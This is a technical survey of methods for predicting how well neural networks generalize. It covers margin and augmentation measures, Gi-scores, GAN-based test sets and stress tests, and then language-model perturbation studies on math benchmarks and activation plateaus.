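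To see what a score means, suppose that a measure orders a fraction a of the pairs correctly in every group, and that both orders are equally common. The score is then

100 · (1 + a·log₂ a + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)).

Ordering 69% of pairs correctly gives a score of about 11, 80% gives 28 and 90% gives 53. But ordering only 20% correctly also gives 28, because a measure that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right. A published score therefore doesn't show the direction of the relationship, which needs to be checked separately.

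The 2019 study used the same kind of score, and its best sharpness measure got 5.4. The contest's winning entry, by Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, averaged 22.9 on the private tasks. It multiplied an index of how poorly the network's features separate the classes by the network's error rate on equal mixtures of training images from the same class.

### Robustness to augmentation

The runner-up scored 10.6 with a simpler method, which Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) describe in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. For each image in a sample of the training data, the program records the predicted class and its probability, alters the image, and runs the network again. If the class stays the same, the penalty is the fall in its probability. If the class changes, the penalty is fixed for each type of alteration: 1 for a brighter image, 6 for a mirror image, and 12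 for a mirror image with stronger colours. The program adds up the penalties, and a larger total predicts a larger gap. A fall in probability from 99% to 90% adds only 0.09, so changed predictions dominate the total.

Aithal and colleagues chose the penalties by trying different values. Their final version scored 41.8 on the public data, about four times its private score, so the score on the tasks used for tuning was a poor predictor of the score on the others.

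The method can also mislead if the networks trained on the same alterations. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists its score as 52.6 on Task 1, where the networks had trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but 11.3 on Task 9, where they had trained on mirrored and shifted ones. Networks that all trained on mirrored images will mostly pass a mirror test, however well they do on new photographs. This may explain part of the drop, but Task 9 also used a different architecture.

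### Perturbation response curves

A test with one size of alteration can miss differences that appear at other sizes. Schiff and colleagues therefore measure accuracy over a range of sizes and plot the results as a perturbation response curve. They reduce the curve to one number, the Gi-score, by adapting the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure income inequality. For mixtures within a class, the steps are:

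1. Mix training images with others of the same class at several values of α from 0 to 0.5, keep the label, and measure the accuracy at each value.
2. Rescale α so that it runs from 0 to 1, and calculate C(t), the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to t.
3. Compare C with the line C(t) = t, which belongs to an ideal network that is always right. The area under that line is ½.
4. Divide the area between the line and C by ½. The result is the Gi-score, and lower is better.

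The table shows two invented networks, each measured at three values of α.

| Network | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | Gi-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 60% | 0.10 |
| B | 100% | 70% | 60% | 0.20 |

For network A, the area under the accuracy curve is ½ × 0.95 = 0.475 up to the middle and 0.475 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.85 up to the end. The area under the straight lines joining 0, 0.475 and 0.85 is 0.45, so the Gi-score is (0.5 − 0.45)/0.5 = 0.10. For network B, the values are 0, 0.425 and 0.75, so the area is 0.40 and the Gi-score is 0.20. Both networks would have 60% accuracy on a test that used only equal mixtures.

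With finely spaced values of α, the Gi-score is a weighted average of the error rate,

Gi = ∫ 2(1 − t)·(1 − A(t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where A(t) is the accuracy. The weight falls from 2 for the smallest alterations to 0 for the largest, so early failures count most. A shorter account of the method, *Gi and Pal Scores* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021), leaves out the division by ½, which changes the values but not the ranking.

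The Gi-score with same-class mixtures averaged 21.4 over all eight tasks, the same as the winning entry, while accuracy on equal mixtures alone averaged 17.5. The Gi-score's results varied widely, with 41.8 on the house-number task but only 0.8 on Task 1, and equal mixtures alone did better on both tasks that used CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. Schiff and colleagues also tried many variants and combinations, the best of which averaged 23.6. They did so after the contest, when the test errors were public, so the best variant would probably do worse on new tasks.

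A separate experiment tested predictions of how networks perform on rotated, shifted or recoloured test images. The Gi-score for the same alteration predicted performance better than plain accuracy on randomly altered training images in 14 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence for using the full curve to predict performance on altered images, but it does not show how the networks would perform on new, unaltered ones.

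### Distance to the decision boundary

Another approach is to measure the input margin, the distance each training image must move before the network's prediction changes. The search ends at a synthetic input on the boundary between two classes. The usual estimate of the margin is again the difference between the two class scores divided by the norm of that difference's gradient.

Plain input margins predict test performance poorly. Their average score was 1.3 on the private tasks in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020). The same paper describes a competition entry that added noise to each layer's input and measured the relative change in that layer's output. This entry came fifth, with a score of 6.5.

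Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, argue that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. For example, let the difference between two class scores be x₁ + 10x₂, and suppose real inputs vary in x₁ but always have x₂ = 0. From the input (2, 0), the nearest boundary point is 2/√101 ≈ 0.2 away, almost entirely in the x₂ direction, while the boundary along x₁ is 2 away. The plain margin is the smaller distance, so it makes the network look fragile because of changes in x₂ that never occur in its data.

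Their "constrained margin" limits the search to directions in which the training data vary a lot:

1. Compute the principal components of the training images, which are the directions of greatest variation, and keep the first few. The researchers kept between three and eight, depending on the dataset.
2. For a correctly classified training image, estimate the distance to the boundary with each rival class, using only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions.
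3. Move a quarter of the way towards the closest boundary, and bring any pixel value outside the dataset's range back to its limit.
4. Repeat from the new point until the distance settles, then average the final distances over 5,000 training images.

The constraint raised the average Kendall's τ between margin and test accuracy from 0.24 to 0.66. On Task 1 it rose from 0.03 to 0.80, but on Task 5 it fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Constrained margins also depended on depth. In Task 1, the relationship between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six, so the measure is more reliable for comparing networks of equal depth.

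The table compares the contest scores on the four private tasks.

| Method | Task 6 (flowers) | Task 7 (pets) | Task 8 (clothing) | Task 9 (CIFAR-10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain input margins | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Noise resilience | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Robustness to augmentation | – | – | 13.8 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Winning entry | 44.0 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 25.9 | 22.9 |
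| Gi-score, same-class mixtures | 42.4 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Constrained margins | 30.5 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 51.5 | 27.0 |

The constrained margin has the best average score, but no method scores best on every task. By the rough conversion above, a score of 27 corresponds to ordering about 80% of pairs correctly. Mouton and colleagues worked after the contest, as Schiff and colleagues did, but used only Tasks 1 to 5 to choose how many components to keep, which makes their private scores more credible.

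Published scores for the same entry sometimes differ. Schiff and colleagues report a score of 0.0 on Task 1 for the winning entry, while Zhang and colleagues report 25.2. Anyone claiming an improvement over an older method should rerun that method on the same networks.

### Images from a generator

Zhang and colleagues took a more direct approach and generated a new test set with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a class name into an image, while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. They trained the GAN on the classifiers' training set, generated at least as many images as that set contained, and used each classifier's accuracy on these images as the prediction of its test accuracy.

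Accuracy on generated images predicted accuracy on test images well. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with a range of architectures, Kendall's τ between the two was 0.851, which means about 93% of pairs of classifiers were in the right order. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, τ was 0.803.

They also calculated R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the variation in test accuracy. It was 0.804 for CIFAR-10 and 0.918 for Tiny ImageNet, using accuracy on generated images as the prediction, with no fitted correction. If the classifiers' test accuracies had a standard deviation of two points (an invented figure), an R² of 0.804 would mean a typical prediction error of 0.9 points.

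In the contest tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on generated images. This measure scored 62.6 on Task 1, 30.3 on Task 8 and 33.5 on Task 9. They left out Tasks 6 and 7, the flower and pet tasks, because small training sets (about 2,000 and 3,700 images) and uneven classes made it hard to train a GAN. The method was therefore unavailable for the tasks with the fewest labels, where a substitute for test data would have been most useful.

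The test's success is surprising. If the generator had merely copied its training images, every classifier would have scored nearly 100% and the test could not have distinguished them. GANs also tend to cover only part of the variety in their training data. To look for an explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared the mean and covariance of the classifiers' features for each class across the training, test and generated images. For classifiers with at least 97% training accuracy, the generated images were closer to the test images than to the training images. A likely reason is that a classifier's features are unusually tidy on the images it has fitted, but not on test or generated images. This explanation is only partial, and Zhang and colleagues know of no theory that accounts for the result.

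One of their experiments shows that the method can mislead, because a detail of the generator's training can favour one group of classifiers over another. They trained a GAN on CIFAR-100 and applied random crops and mirroring only to the real images. Accuracy on the generated images then differed substantially from test accuracy for classifiers trained without these alterations, but hardly changed for classifiers trained with them.

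Mouton and colleagues object that this kind of test may be useful in practice but does not link generalization to any property of the network. They are right, but a team that only has to choose between networks does not need to know why one generalizes better than another.

The result also comes from GANs that date from 2021 or earlier and produced small images. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for image generation, but more realistic images do not necessarily give better predictions. A large public generator may have been trained on the test images, and its images may reflect different conventions about what belongs to a class, so a team that uses one needs to validate it again.

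### What accuracy on synthetic inputs proves

There is a simple theorem that links synthetic accuracy to real accuracy. Let P be the distribution of real labelled examples and Q the distribution of synthetic ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The network's answer differs from the label" is one such event, so

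| error on P − error on Q | ≤ TV.

If a network has 93% accuracy on Q and the distance is 0.05, its accuracy on P is between 88% and 98%. If the 93% comes from a sample of 10,000 synthetic inputs, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.36 points on each side, so the range becomes 86.6% to 99.4%.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose a tenth of real photographs were taken at night, and the generator matches the daytime photographs perfectly but never produces a night scene. The distance is 0.1. If a network is 93% accurate on the generated images but wrong on every night photograph, its accuracy on real photographs is 83.7%, close to the lower limit of 83%.

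The distance counts every difference, including those that don't affect the network. Real photographs usually have 256 brightness levels. Adding a little Gaussian noise moves nearly every pixel off those levels, so an observer could always tell the noisy images from the originals. The distance is therefore 1, which makes the bound vacuous even if the noise never changes a prediction.

For images and text, you can rarely show that the distance is small, but you can show that it is large by training a detector to separate real from synthetic examples. With equal numbers of each, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the distance. For a distance of 0.05, that is 52.5%. If your detector reaches 90% on fresh examples, the distance is at least about 0.8. If it stays near 50%, the distance could still be large, because a better detector might succeed. Zhang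 and colleagues note that GAN discriminators can often still recognize generated images at the end of training, so the theorem probably doesn't explain why their predictions were accurate.

The practical alternative is to calibrate the synthetic test against held-out data. Suppose you test 20 networks on both, and held-out accuracy minus synthetic accuracy ranges from −1 to +2 percentage points. If a new network comes from the same process as these 20, the chance that its difference falls outside that range is at most 2 in 21, or about 10%. A synthetic accuracy of 93% then suggests a held-out accuracy between 92% and 95%.

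This no longer holds if the new network has a different architecture, if it trained on images from the generator, or if you picked it from many candidates for its high synthetic accuracy. If the held-out set is still available and untouched, testing the new network on it directly gives a better answer. Calibration is more useful when a team must compare hundreds of candidates and wants to save the held-out set for the final candidate.

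### Equal test accuracy, different results under stress

Synthetic inputs can also reveal differences between models that a held-out test set misses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

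They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine this rate but not β and D separately. For example, the invented values β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

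D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On the ordinary validation images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary images could easily score 17% and 22% on the pixelated ones. With 50,000 images, sampling error is only about 0.2 points, which is too small to explain the spread.

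Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on corrupted ones. Accuracy under one type of corruption also did not predict accuracy under another, so a network that does well on pixelated images may still do badly on blurred ones. A larger model, trained on far more images, reached 86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on pixelated images. Its spread under pixelation was smaller, at 0.8 points, but its spread under reduced contrast was 1.9 points.

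D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests and distinguish three types. A stratified test compares accuracy across subgroups of the ordinary test set, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test measures average accuracy on a different distribution, such as the pixelated images. A contrastive test alters individual inputs and checks whether each output changes as it should, which can reveal failures that don't show up in an average.

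Stress tests can also use real inputs. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random initialization. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in how reliable their probabilities were for the new type. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, but chance would not easily explain the difference in spread (p = 0.007).

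None of this casts doubt on the held-out estimate of average error, which rare inputs barely affect. If heavily pixelated images make up 0.1% of the training distribution, a ten-point difference in accuracy on them changes the average by only 0.01 points. If they make up 30% of the images from a new group of users, the same difference changes the average for that group by three points.

The results of a stress test apply only to the network tested, because retraining with the same code and data can change them. A team relying on these results should test the exact network it will deploy and repeat the test after every retraining. Training and testing several copies with different random seeds also helps, because it shows how much the results vary with the seed.

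## Perturbation studies of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A tester can't change text by an arbitrarily small amount, as they could an image, because there is nothing between "cat" and "car". Researchers therefore use two substitutes for a slope. They edit the text and compare the model's answers, or they perturb its activations (the lists of numbers it computes from the text), which can change by any amount.

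### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function with two possible outputs, at a given string of n bits, is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings.

The parity of a bit string is whether its number of ones is even or odd, so every flip changes it. On three bits, its sensitivity is 3 at every string, so its average sensitivity is 3. Majority is whether a string has more ones than zeros. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes it. At each of the other six strings, two flips do. For example, flipping either 1 in 110 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. The average sensitivity is therefore (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. On n bits, parity's average sensitivity is n, while majority's grows only as √n. On 101 bits, the two values are 101 and about 8.

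Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of long inputs only at a sharp minimum. They measure sharpness by adding a random vector Δ of length ρ to the weights θ and averaging the squared change in the output T over all strings and directions:

L = E( T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ) )².

For outputs of +1 and −1, L is at least the ratio of average sensitivity to n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. This holds in the limit of long inputs, however small ρ is. For parity the ratio is 1, so on long enough inputs a tiny random change to the weights makes a parity network no better than one that always outputs 0, which has a mean squared error of 1. For majority the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound on sharpness.

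Attention in a transformer averages over positions, so changing one of n input bits usually changes the output at other positions by only about 1/n. Layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard spread, can amplify this small difference if their spread was close to zero. Changing the weights slightly disturbs that spread and removes most of the amplification.

In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. A typical random function on ten bits has an average sensitivity of about 5, since flipping any one of the bits changes the answer half the time. The trained transformers labelled the remaining strings in a way that made the whole function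 less sensitive than the original. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites three other studies that found a bias towards low sensitivity. One of them also found that lower sensitivity went with better robustness and flatter minima, according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025).

Low sensitivity, like other kinds of smoothness, does not guarantee accuracy, and Hahn and Rofin warn that a bias towards it may not help on real data. Their theorem also covers only transformers that have a single output and let every position attend to every other, whereas most language models attend only to earlier tokens.

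Writing out intermediate steps avoids the difficulty with parity. If the model writes the parity of the bits read so far, each new step depends only on the previous parity and the next input bit. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

### Templates for school mathematics

Changing one random character in ordinary text usually produces a misspelling and occasionally a different question. Testers therefore choose their edits deliberately, and what a drop in accuracy means depends on what the edit does to the problem.

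| Edit | Correct answer | Solution method |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, or a reversible code | Same | Same, after decoding |
| Irrelevant clause | Same | Same |
| New names and numbers | Usually new | Same |
| Extra relevant clause | Usually new | Usually longer |
| Changed condition | Usually new | May be different |

A model that has learned a method for solving a problem should do about as well after the problem is changed, provided the same method still works. If the changed problem needs a different method, a drop in performance may only mean that the new problem is harder.

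In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with variable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question to make 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models. In further versions, they added either relevant clauses, such as another price change in a phone tariff, or a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models, all from 2024.

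| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One relevant clause added | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

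Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the original questions may have leaked into the training data, and that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Changing the names and numbers is the best test of leakage because it leaves the solution method the same, but the resulting drops in accuracy are small enough for sampling noise to matter.

For Phi-3.5-mini, the scores on the 50 generated sets had a mean of 82.1 and a standard deviation of 3.4. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the original score of 88.0 as exact. The mean of 50 sets has a standard error of about 0.5, so under this test the difference of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) for a test that treats the two sets of questions as two samples. The original score then has its own sampling error of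 over three points, and the difference is only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under those assumptions.

The original score was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models, but this strengthens the case less than it may seem, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easier than their variants, all the original scores would be higher. The spread between generated sets is also unsurprising, because the score of a model that gets each of 100 questions right with probability 82.1%, independently, has a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

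Generating more versions of each template would not solve the problem, because each template still has only one original question for comparison. With 1,000 templates instead of 100, the noise would fall from 3.4 points to about 1.1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the same point about its own 100-template test, in which accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 and 1.8 for Gemma 3. It adds that the templates come from GSM8K, so even the new versions may resemble a model's training data.

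The larger drops are well beyond sampling noise, but they have other possible explanations. Extra relevant clauses make a problem longer, and even a constant error rate per step would lower accuracy on longer problems. Irrelevant clauses should not change the answer, and in one of the team's examples they clearly don't. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another example is less clear. The question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might wonder whether to leave out the donated items. Giving the same questions to people would show how much of the drop comes from ambiguity.

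The size of the edit also matters, as it does for images. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) gradually strengthened a single type of numerical perturbation and found drops of up to 51.55%, according to the overview in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

### Edits that change the method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, separated the two kinds of edit. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students write two variants of each. The simple variant has a new answer but the same method. The hard variant looks almost as similar to the original as the simple one does, but the original method no longer solves it. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models.

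| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Some problems came from MATH's public training split and others from its test split, which allows a direct check for memorization. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but 5.2% of the original test problems. On the simple variants, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the numbers in them changed. o1-mini solved 93.9% of the original training problems and 94.8% of the original test problems, with no sign of memorized answers.

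The drop on hard variants is harder to interpret, because the annotators wrote them to require more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues looked for a more specific failure: applying the original method without checking that it still fits. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

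The team inspected 20 errors from each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization of this kind. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 19% to 64% for o1-mini and 9% to 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To tell whether a model failed because it applied a memorized method or because the problem was hard, a tester would also need new problems that are equally hard but do not resemble any well-known problem.

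### Models from 2026

Newer models have been much more stable in some tests. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition, in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing words, interleaving two problems or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. They explained the rule in the prompt when a rewrite needed decoding. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller models with public weights.

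The mathematics stays the same in these rewrites, but the model has to decode the text first. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Since the problems were the same, the drop reflects the difficulty of reading the grid. An answer also counted as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, so long decoding could use up the space for the solution.

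Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals, possibly because safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. A refusal is a failure for the user but not evidence of bad reasoning, so testers should report refusals separately. GPT-5.4's small drop does not rule out memorization, because the rewrites keep every number and the final answer. A model that had memorized an AIME answer could still recall it after decoding the text.

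Ordinary typing errors can do more damage than these codes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88% to 77% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 95% to 79% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. The average drop was larger, at 14.7 points, when the model reasoned at length before answering. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the damage worse, but with only 100 questions per task, a difference of a few points between the two modes could be noise. The labels also need to be checked after typing errors are added, because an error in a digit can change the correct answer.

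*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on scientific tasks that take several turns of conversation. Average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2% across 13 types of perturbation. Current models therefore still lose accuracy under perturbation, but an average over 13 types cannot show whether the loss came from edits that made the tasks harder.

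### Plateaus in the activations

After each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer reads this list and adds to it. Researchers call these running lists the residual stream. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's activations to another's:

1. Run the model on prompts A and B, and record the activations a and b at the last token after the first layer.
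2. Run it on prompt A again, replacing a with a + α(b − a), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Measure the distance d(α) between the final-layer activations and those of the unaltered run on A, and divide it by d(1).

In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues compared "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same prompt ending in "was in". The curve stayed nearly flat, jumped, and was nearly flat again. When two prompts differed only in whether they ended with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. They conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

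The team then tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. Models with random weights gave almost straight curves. The jumps became steeper with more training and in larger models. Since each curve must rise from 0 to 1, flatter ends require a steeper middle. If 80% of the path is flat, the remaining 20% has an average slope of 5. Ranking these models by their steepest slope, treating smoother as better, would therefore put the larger and better-trained ones last.

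Stable regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. Between two prompts, the output typically jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of internal gates changed sign. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

### Real and synthetic activations

Plateaus surround the activations that a model produces from real text, but not every point in the same space. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this difference to test how realistic their synthetic activations were. They built these using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents. The simpler version replaced each latent with another that is active about equally often. The structured version also copied the angles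 between the strongest latent and the others.

In one test, the team moved from a real activation towards a target in 100 equal steps and recorded the step at which the final-layer output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 for real targets, 52 for random ones, 50 for the simpler synthetic ones and 43 for the structured ones. The structured activations were therefore close to real ones on this measure. But when the team started from each type of activation and moved towards random points, the structured ones had less pronounced plateaus than the real ones. Synthetic inputs can therefore match real inputs on the property they were designed to reproduce but differ on another that affects the network's response.

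### Directions that break a plateau

Plateaus may help a model reduce noise among its internal signals. Many researchers think language models represent more features (such as gender or language) than they have dimensions. The features' directions would then overlap slightly, and each active feature would add a little noise to the others. A model that reduces this noise should respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of directions.

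In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They measured the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation at which the response near the end of the model crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they took the largest response to each direction alone and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two.

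They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parts of the perturbation along each direction when the plateau breaks, each divided by the amount that breaks it when that direction is used alone. The fitted curve is

u₁^p + u₂^p = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the perturbation matters once each direction has been rescaled by its sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, a perturbation that mixes directions must be larger than one along a single direction to have the same effect. The table gives the average p for pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B.

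| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

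The most informative comparison is between directions from matched texts and directions from randomly paired texts, because they differ mainly in whether the pairs share a concept. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models. But the effect is small. For example, if two equally sensitive directions each break the plateau at 20°, an even mixture of them breaks it at about 21° when p is 2.3.

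In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and fell towards 2 as the directions moved away from them. The values in language models may therefore be low because the chosen directions only approximate the real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might occur because the model pushes unusual activations back towards the ones that real text produces, rather than because of error correction.

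### Stable answers that are wrong

A stable output can still be wrong, as with noisy copies of an image. Plateau measurements compare a model's perturbed output only with its own unperturbed output, so a model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" can have as wide a plateau as one that completes it with "Canberra".

The same is true of edits to the text. A model that wrongly subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis may answer 185 instead of 190 for ten different wordings of the problem, and taking the most common answer would not reveal the mistake. An answer can also be wrong because it stays the same when it should change. If Oliver picks 45 kiwis on Friday instead of 44, the total rises to 193, and a model that still answers 190 is wrong.

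A contrastive stress test can catch both mistakes if it pairs each problem with an edited version that has a different answer, and gives credit only when the model answers both versions correctly. A model with 90% accuracy on the originals and 90% on the edited versions could answer both correctly in 80% to 90% of the pairs. If the problems come from templates, a program can calculate the correct answers, so labelling the edited versions takes almost no work.
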